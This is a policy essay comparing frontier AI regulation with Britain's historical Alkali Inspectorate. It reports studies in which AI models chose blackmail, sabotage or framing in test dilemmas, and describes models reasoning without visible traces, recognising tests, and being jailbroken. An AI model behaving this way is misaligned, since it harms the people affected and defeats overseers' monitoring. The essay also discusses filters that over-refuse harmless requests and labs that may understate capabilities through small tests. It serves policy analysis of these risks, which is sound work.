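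Because the ban would apply to new obligations, it might most hinder efforts to tighten existing rules. New York's office could be unable to use its power to write rules. In November Trahan published a different approach, "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive and the federal standard would replace weaker ones. Britain tried the equivalent of a ceiling in 1968, when it took away councils' power to prosecute registered works under the Clean Air Acts.

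In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord in which they made promises to the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The association that alkali makers planned before 1863 failed because it could not bring in every firm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, sees the same weakness in AI. Even if most labs behave well, he wrote in November, "all it takes is the defection of one company" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

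Britain's strength is in testing. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs its own researchers and tests frontier models, often before their release. It tests by agreement with the labs, and cannot require them to provide a model or stop them from releasing one. In the King's Speech of July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament does not appear to have passed such an Act by December 2026.

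The table compares these regimes with the Alkali Inspectorate under the 1906 Act.

| | Alkali Inspectorate | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines good practice | Inspectors, in talks with industry | Experts drafting a Code for the Commission | Each lab, in its own framework | Each lab, subject to any rules from the new office | No one in law |
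| Can it change without legislation? | Yes, through presumptive limits | Yes, by revising the Code | Labs can change their frameworks, but officials cannot | Yes, if the office writes rules | Does not apply |
| Prior approval | Yes, for new works | No, but the lab must report on the model | No | No | No |
| Right of entry | Yes, without warning | Access to models and documents | No, officials receive reports | Reports, unless the office's rules add more | Only by agreement |
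| Sanction | £20 for a first failure to use BPM | Up to 3% of turnover, and removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| What the public sees | General limits, but not each works' emissions | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Frameworks, model reports and yearly incident totals | The same frameworks and model reports | Findings the institute chooses to publish |

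The European regime resembles BPM most closely, and its fines and published summaries improve on the original. The American states are better at publishing than the alkali inspectors were, but weaker on nearly everything else. No regime in the table lets an official refuse a new model in advance, whereas the inspectors got much of their bargaining strength from their power to refuse new works.

### Principles now, rules later

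*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) places AI safety requirements on a scale from general principles to specific rules. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules are easier for firms to follow and for regulators to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave firms less certain of what the law requires and cost more to enforce.

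Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles, require regulators to closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly build the regulators' expertise, so that more of the requirements can become rules as practices mature. They base this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that the labs are best placed to improve those practices.

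The alkali record supports the general idea, since the numerical limit suited the one gas that had a full remedy and the best-practice duty suited the rest. But Parliament let its limit go out of date, so it would be wiser to leave the later rules to a body that can revise them, as the inspectors revised their presumptive limits.

The assumption about the labs is the most worrying. A lab may be best placed to improve a safeguard and still have little reason to do it, as Ogus argued about polluters. Close supervision is supposed to overcome this reluctance, but governments are often slow to pay for it, as Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution found.

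The European arrangement follows the recommended sequence fairly well. The Act sets out a principle, the Code adds detail, and technical standards are still to come. California and New York have no principle for a regulator to apply. They may gather evidence that could be used to write one, but an official who reads a poor framework today has no legal grounds to ask for a better one.

### Amodei's plan

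The fullest proposal for a federal law comes from the head of a company it would regulate. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five elements that a law should contain.

A lab would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access. These measures go well beyond SB 53, because someone other than the lab would examine both the model and the safeguards. They also cover internal use, which is the weak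 point of the European Act.

The fourth element is a waiting period, because labs already use their models to write code and run experiments, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their own successors without human involvement. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period substantially.

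The last is a way to pace the whole industry. Amodei had considered capping the computing power that labs spend on capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, because this rewards a lab for making its models safer. Government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh, an investor, calls the combination close to a licence to train.

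Most of this resembles how the Alkali Inspectorate worked. The power to block is like the certificate that a new works needed before it could open, and the evaluators are like the resident inspector at St Helens. The length of the wait and the matching safeguards could both become stricter without a new law. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Critics in the 1970s saw the Inspectorate in much the same way.

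Anthropic has begun to act on parts of the plan without a law. It says it will wait 14 days after training each model before using it for research on future models, and it has delayed its next training run from November to January. Under a BPM duty, an inspector could point to one lab's 14-day wait as workable and ask the others why they could not do the same. Without such a duty, Amodei relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which job candidates and customers who favour a careful lab push its rivals to copy it. Some careful firms in the alkali trade asked for a law because their example had not been enough.

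### The objections

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is his position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf added in his newsletter that outside monitoring of banks works only because regulators can impose serious penalties. That is a strong objection to evaluators whom a lab invites in, and the inspectors under Integrated Pollution Control also found that persuasion needed a "big stick". The objection is weaker against the November plan, which would give government the power to penalise labs. Manufacturers helped draft the 1863 Act and it still cut acid gas, so the terms of a law deserve more scrutiny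 than its sponsor.

Other critics want something more like a fixed rule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators. But the group is more positive than Amodei about a cap on the computing power used for AI research, and doubts that regulators can yet judge whether safeguards match capabilities. Lifland expects disputes over blocked models to be unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but would still rather give the government the power to block models than leave the judgement to companies.

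The best case for a numerical limit over a standard of practice is that an inspector can measure computing power, as Smith could measure the gas in a flue, and a lab cannot change the reading by argument. But a cap treats careful and careless labs alike. A government could cap total activity, which BPM did not do, and also require labs to use the best safeguards within that cap.

Lifland also thinks the proposed wait is too short. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The group would prefer an early pause and an international agreement,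 because it thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

Advocates of liability say courts can make labs careful without a regulator having to define good practice. Negligence law already contains a standard of evolving practice, because a lab that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm, and what counts as reasonable rises as better safeguards spread. But it works only after the harm, and only up to what the defendant can pay. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard saves the public $5 billion on average but saves the lab only $500 million, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it. Gabriel Weil's *Tort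 Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes closing this gap with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. Under Amodei's plan, a lab could not defend itself in court just by showing that it had obeyed the AI law. The chief alkali inspector's certificate of compliance did provide a defence, so neighbours bore the harm from his mistakes. Amodei's approach seems better for harms on the scale that safety frameworks address.

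Others want little or no new law. The White House has argued for a light national standard in place of many state ones, and a company that faces different rules in every state has a real complaint. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. OpenAI's leaders have suggested a middle course, with shared limits on how capable AI becomes that labs would raise only as safeguards are proven. Parekh notes that they did not propose a government role or any enforcement.

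Supporters of waiting also say that nobody yet knows enough to regulate well. That is a reason to avoid detailed rules, as Schuett and colleagues would agree, but a poor reason to avoid inspection, because many alkali makers learned what they were releasing from inspections.

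## What would count as best practicable means for a frontier AI model?

BPM worked best when an inspector could measure the emission, point to a works already using a remedy, and see any damage in time to ask for more. These conditions hold in some areas of frontier AI safety but not others. Filters against misuse come closest to the alkali case, followed by the security of model files and then training that shapes a model's aims. Most of the public evidence comes from the labs themselves, especially Anthropic, so the old problem of firms supplying their own figures applies here too.

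### Filters against misuse

A misuse filter, which labs call a classifier, is an AI system that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks material that could help someone do serious harm. The better designs now work in two stages. A light filter handles the vast majority of conversations and sends anything doubtful to a stronger one. Anthropic says this makes the system much cheaper to run and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic has also built detectors that pick up patterns in the main model's internal activity as it writes, reusing computation the model has already done. OpenAI has described a similar two-stage monitor for biology since 2025.

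Labs also adjust the filter to the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing defensive or medical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters.

A lab can measure how often a filter misses dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of both. Without filters, 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks on a model succeeded. With filters, 4.4% did. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%. The share of attacks that failed with filters, 95.6%, happens to be close to the 95% of acid gas that the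 1863 Act required alkali works to condense.

Figures like these depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way to bypass the filters. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models were back by 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic maintains that the method had given access only to routine defensive work. Either way, blocking one known method is little evidence that the filter would stop methods nobody has reported yet.

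Testers therefore also measure effort, by giving skilled people time to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden request. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that the expert time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still not long, but the increase is good evidence of progress, and better than a lab's own figures because the institute does not sell the models.

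The burden a safety measure imposes, which is part of judging what is "practicable", is easier to see for AI models than it was for cement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company tuned the launch filters conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 100,000 were a serious attempt at misuse, a filter that triggered in 5% of sessions would interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to get its writer moved to a weaker model.

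Anthropic defended the broad biology filter on the grounds that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with outside experts. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A BPM inspector should welcome this if the new filter misses no more attacks than the old one did. To judge that, the inspector would need both filters' miss rates on the same attacks.

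Filters can also fall behind the models they guard. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This pause is separate from the delay to the company's next training run. The release pause goes further than BPM did, because an alkali owner who used the best means available could keep working however much gas still escaped, while Anthropic paused release after judging that its best means were not good enough.

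### Security of model files

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring, so theft can undo most other safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the nearest thing to an agreed scale. It catalogues 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. A lab at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, and one at the highest can withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. They thought labs could not reach the top level without years of work and help from national security agencies. Good practice below that level is familiar: few people with access, two-person approval for sensitive steps, encryption, constant monitoring and a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic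 announced more than 100 such controls in May 2025, including a cap on the rate of outgoing data.

A cap on the rate of outbound data is about as close as this area gets to Smith's flue reading. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in five and a half hours. At one megabyte a second it would take 23 days, which would give the security team a fair chance of noticing. An inspector could check the cap in an afternoon, but a lab's security as a whole is harder to check because the weakest point might be an employee with a grudge. Labs hire people to attack their systems and report what they find, but those reports rarely become public because they would help a thief.

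The record of past thefts is also a poor guide. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so a lab that knows of no theft may have missed one. Alkali makers in 1864 did not know what they were releasing either, but their neighbours could smell the gas.

The labs' actions are more informative. Anthropic put off training its next model partly to tighten security around the weights, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and over recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. A company that accepts a delay of at least six weeks probably thinks its present security would be inadequate for the next model. An inspector could fairly ask the other labs why their own security is adequate.

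### Training that shapes a model's aims

The third safeguard is alignment training, which labs use to make a model pursue the aims they intend and avoid harmful ones, even when it works alone. Even the methods for measuring whether this training works are in doubt.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what works. The researchers tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. Without further training, the model took the bad option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing the assistant behaving well, reduced the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of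 examples reduced it to about 1%.

The model did no better on separate audits of its general behaviour, though anyone who saw only the test scores would think the training had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect but removes little of it. An alkali owner did much the same when he drew extra air into his flue to dilute the gas.

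Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice carried over better. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the effect of 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model did best on the overall audit. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

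Two other studies offer limited support for the same conclusion. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training after showing them different documents about how they were meant to behave, and the models ended up with different values. An inspector who examined only the last stage of training would therefore miss part of what determines the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to fix ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes held up on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, though the study covered only faults that people already knew how to measure.

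Lindsey (2026), by contrast, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's research into what goes on inside models, and this December judgement covers newer models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues used. The two accounts are compatible, since in the May experiments, too, the most obvious method generalised badly. They differ on how reassuring the better methods are, which depends on whether the audits resemble the situations that matter, and nobody can yet show that they do.

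Measurement is also becoming harder. Labs catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. One response is to inspect the model's internal activity directly, which researchers are still learning to do.

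The labs therefore give their overall verdicts in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had judged most current models pretty well aligned but worried about future ones. Smith could defend his figure of 1.28%, but an inspector choosing between "low" and "very low" would be relying on the lab's opinion.

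For misalignment, BPM could still require labs to use the training methods that generalise best, keep some tests out of training, and let outsiders run those tests. It could not set a presumptive limit yet, because a lab could meet any figure by training on the test.

### A draft note for misuse filters

A limit is possible for filters. The draft below follows the Inspectorate's practice of agreeing one standard for a whole class of plant. It is inferred from the alkali record and the evidence on filters, and no regulator has proposed it.

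| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model on general release that, unfiltered, could give real help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon or mounting a serious cyberattack |
| Required measures | Two-stage checks on requests and answers; detectors on the model's internal activity; suspension of an account after three serious blocked attempts; identity checks before anyone gets a less filtered version; the means to change the filter or withdraw the model within a day |
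| Presumptive limit | At least 99.9% of attempts blocked, and no universal jailbreak found |
| Test method | Outside testers make 3,000 varied attempts that the lab has not seen, none of which may succeed, and skilled attackers then spend 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak; testers repeat both for each new model and each major change to the filter, and the lab publishes the results with its rate of false alarms |
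| Review date | Three months after issue, or at once if any lab does markedly better or somebody finds a serious weakness; if nobody renews the note, labs can no longer rely on it |

The 3,000 attempts come from a rule of thumb in statistics. If a test of *n* attempts produces no successes, we can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, which for 3,000 attempts is one in 1,000. The test is deliberately harsh. A filter that let through one attempt in 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time, while one that let through one in 10,000 would pass about three times in four. As under BPM, failing would be evidence of a breach, but the lab could still try to show that no better filter existed at a bearable cost.

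The draft sets no limit on false alarms, but labs would have to publish how often they occur. Without that requirement, the easiest way to pass would be to block every question about protein. An inspector who saw one lab reach 99.9% with few false alarms could ask the others to match it. Anthropic already sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and can widen or narrow a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway.

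### Why 95% worked for acid gas

The table shows what the 95% rule for acid gas would mean for a filter, assuming attempts are independent. If a filter blocks a share *b* of attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *b*ⁿ.

| Share of attempts blocked | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
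| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

At 95%, someone who can try 20 times will probably get through. At 99.9% the chance is about 2%.

A 95% rule suited acid gas because the damage rose roughly in proportion to the amount released. Condensing 95% of the gas spared most of the trees, and the remaining 5% did perhaps a twentieth of the harm. With the worst kinds of AI misuse, a single success may cause most of the harm, and people who are blocked keep looking for ways past the filter. Harm from more common misuse, such as mass-produced scam messages, does rise with volume, so a filter that stops 95% of attempts would be worth having, though scammers would also retry.

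Real attempts are not independent. The table overstates the risk when a person repeats the same failed request, which will usually fail again, and understates it when someone learns from each failure or shares a method that works. The account rule in the draft note therefore matters. At three blocked attempts per account, someone who wanted 1,000 tries would need more than 300 accounts, and opening that many is conspicuous.

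Many people may also be trying. If 500 people each made 20 independent attempts, about 320 would get past the 95% filter at least once. About ten would get past the 99.9% filter, which is still a lot if any of them wants to make a pathogen.

However, one answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Suppose a project needs ten separate pieces of forbidden help, with 20 tries at each. Even if the safeguards block only 95% of tries, the chance of getting all ten is about 1%, and at 99.9% it is negligible. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because whoever finds it gets all ten answers with one method. This is why the draft note includes 200 hours of expert attack, which is probably a better guide to the worst risks than the percentage of tries blocked.

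### Ten years or ten weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. The Inspectorate revised its limits every 10 to 15 years. At Anthropic's pace, a limit that lasted that long would have to cover some 40 to 80 versions of one product line. With several labs releasing models, a new one comes out every few weeks.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers faced with AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. An inspectorate with only a general power to revise its limits can also be slow, so an early review date, after which unreviewed limits lapse, would help more.

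Old plants stayed under old limits because replacing their equipment was expensive. But a lab can change a filter on every copy of a model it hosts at once, so there would be little reason to let old models keep an old standard. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5 was launched, stopped by the government, given a new filter and returned to service in about three weeks.

But this holds only for models that stay on the lab's own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. An inspector would have one chance to apply the duty to these models, before release, and the draft note would not fit them at all.

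Even with faster reviews, a standard based on the best available technique could be too weak. Alkali standards followed technique, but the standard a model needs depends on its capabilities, which can grow faster than filters improve. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 because the newer model was better at cyberattacks, and by November Anthropic was holding models back. Under a pure BPM duty, a lab with a more dangerous model would comply with the law by using the same filter, provided it was still the best available.

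### Harm that cannot be undone

Williams's objection to BPM, that it does not suit work where a failure could be catastrophic, applies to all three safeguards. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, instructions for a pathogen cannot be unlearned, and developers might not get a second chance to contain a model that had copied itself beyond their reach. Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones in its *Risk Report* (2026). It judges that a model with severe hidden misalignment in all its behaviour is very unlikely, but that its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

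The usual reply is that practicable duties already govern some very dangerous industries. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it covers nuclear power stations, chemical plants and oil platforms. In its last years, the Alkali Inspectorate was part of the body that enforced the Act. The courts have read the phrase strictly since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which allows an employer to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

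Such a test becomes very demanding when the possible harm is huge, so a duty limited to what is practicable need not be lenient. British officials value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million. If a disaster would kill a million people, a safeguard that cut its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 100 lives on average, and a lab would have to spend about £200 million on it before the cost matched the benefit.

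The reply is correct but incomplete, because these industries do not rely on the duty alone. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost any circumstances, whatever it costs to reduce. A nuclear operator needs a licence, must justify its design in a written safety case, and must shut down if the regulator orders it to. Practicability determines how much further the operator must reduce risk once it is within those limits. Engineers can also estimate the risk from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody could defend the previous paragraph's figure of one in 10,000 for an AI safeguard.

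This suggests a BPM duty for AI with a fixed minimum beneath it. The minimum for filters could be a figure in the draft note, and labs could not plead excessive cost for models that could help make weapons capable of killing very large numbers of people. The minimum for weights could be a level on the RAND scale, which the lab must reach before it trains a model. Alignment has no figure to use, so its minimum would have to be a power to halt training, internal use or release when the evidence is bad or too thin to judge.

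CyberScoop reports that Amodei would give the decision to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, if Congress passed a law to allow it. The June export controls showed that the US government can already stop a model quickly, though with a tool that Congress designed for trade. Any such power will sometimes stop a safe model, and the lab will lose money. The alkali makers of St Helens got years of grace because their trade was in trouble, but a lab below the minimum could not get extra time on those grounds.

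## Could inspectors of AI labs know enough and stay independent?

An official who can stop a model must know when to do so and be willing to do it. The alkali inspectors had trouble with both. By the 1970s they got most of their emission figures from the firms they inspected, and after the war they went twenty years without prosecuting anyone. Three public bodies now do somewhat similar work for AI: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the European Commission's AI Office, and a small centre in the US Commerce Department that tests models and writes guidance. The US centre recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

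### Staff, money and access

In 1974 each alkali inspector had 58 works to watch. Perhaps half a dozen American companies work at the frontier of AI, so the new bodies have more staff for each company than the Inspectorate had for each works.

| | AISI | EU AI Office | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 100 technical staff | 71 in the two units for compliance and frontier risks | Less than a third of AISI's staff |
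| Can it demand a model for testing? | No | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| Can it stop a model? | No | It can restrict or withdraw one on the European market | No, though other US officials used export controls to do so in June 2026 |

AISI has £66 million a year, about $88 million. The US centre gets $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's US total nearer $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan. At $200,000 a person, $10 million would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

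The EU AI Office plans to add about 40 posts to its two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 110, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Pay may matter more than head count. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of them called it a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave, so the institute has to keep replacing its most knowledgeable staff.

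Britain's weak point is access, which depends on the labs' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The labs may have had little choice. Two weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher 2026) cited a *Telegraph* report that the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision.

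In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differ. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of a statutory right of access among ten gaps in British policy. A statute would help only up to a point. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but it could not compel an American company to hand over a model that the American government wanted to keep at home. The Alkali Inspectorate did not face this problem, because no works could shut out an inspector on a foreign government's orders.

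The US centre is closer to the labs but has less influence over what happens to their models. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026). As Transformer notes, though, nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government took the model offline in June, and the test results apparently had little effect on the decision.

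### What the labs alone know

Officials who test a finished model see roughly what an alkali inspector saw at the chimney, and learn little about what happens inside the lab. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the labs train their models. A lab can also have a stronger model in internal use that no outsider has tested.

Even basic facts about AI models can be private. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. If Kaplan is right, a law drafted around the best public estimates would miss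 some of the models it was meant to cover.

Kaplan's statement also helps Anthropic, because Amodei wants the law to use a capability threshold instead of a cap on computing power. It could still be true, but nobody outside the company can check it, though an inspector with a right to see the computing records probably could.

The labs do not know everything about their own models either. AISI's team got past the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it, according to The New York Times. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the US centre found, according to Transformer. The centre may have found some that the companies left out. Smith's inspectors likewise told makers things they did not know about their own works. These cases are the best evidence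 that an outside body can know something useful without knowing as much as the firm.

Good tests cost money, though. AISI warned in July 2026 that a low-budget evaluation can understate a model's ability to mount cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model completes an attack on 2% of its attempts, a tester who can afford ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and one who can afford 200 has a 98% chance. The first tester would probably report that the model can't do it. A regulator with a small budget can therefore reach a false conclusion, not just a less precise one.

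### Would labs hold back safety techniques?

The ratchet effect, in which a firm hides what it can do for fear of a stricter target, arises only when a regulator can require every firm to adopt what one firm discovers. No AI regulator could do that until the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Anthropic's papers on filters and alignment training report drawbacks and failures as well as successes, but they were published when doing so carried almost no regulatory risk, so they are weak evidence of how labs would behave under a best-practice duty.

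The labs would probably still be open about some techniques. Alignment training that makes a model follow its user's intentions also makes it a better product, much as condensed acid could become bleaching powder. Filters are more like precipitators because they earn nothing directly, and they also use computing power and annoy customers. The economic model implies that a lab would advertise an expensive filter only if its rivals would find it harder to match.

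Anthropic's behaviour fits that prediction, since it publishes a lot about its filters and also asks for laws that would bind its competitors. But its behaviour also fits the simpler explanation that the company wants safer models. In November, Anthropic announced that its misuse filters were inadequate, which a lab worried mainly about giving regulators ideas would be unlikely to do. This is modest evidence against concealment, at least at one company.

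Some evidence points the other way. California fines a large lab for breaking its own safety framework, so a lab that promises more can be fined for more. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both facts give a lab reasons to commit to less than it could do, though neither shows a lab hiding a technique.

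Labs probably have more to gain from understating what a model can do than from hiding a safeguard. Safety frameworks, and Amodei's plan, impose stricter measures once a model passes a capability threshold. A lab could keep a model's test results below the threshold, without lying, by testing on a small budget. Inspectors can guard against this by setting the test budget themselves. AISI can afford to do so, but the US centre mostly cannot.

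The EU's powers will eventually allow a better test. If labs keep publishing safety methods that pay for themselves but publish fewer of the expensive ones, the ratchet effect will be a plausible explanation.

### Who works for whom

The 1906 Act barred anyone employed by a chemical works from serving as an inspector. A similar ban that covered former lab employees would exclude many of the AI institutes' staff. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became AISI's vice-chair in September and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Transformer's *Hiring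 struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the EU office recruited from Google and AISI.

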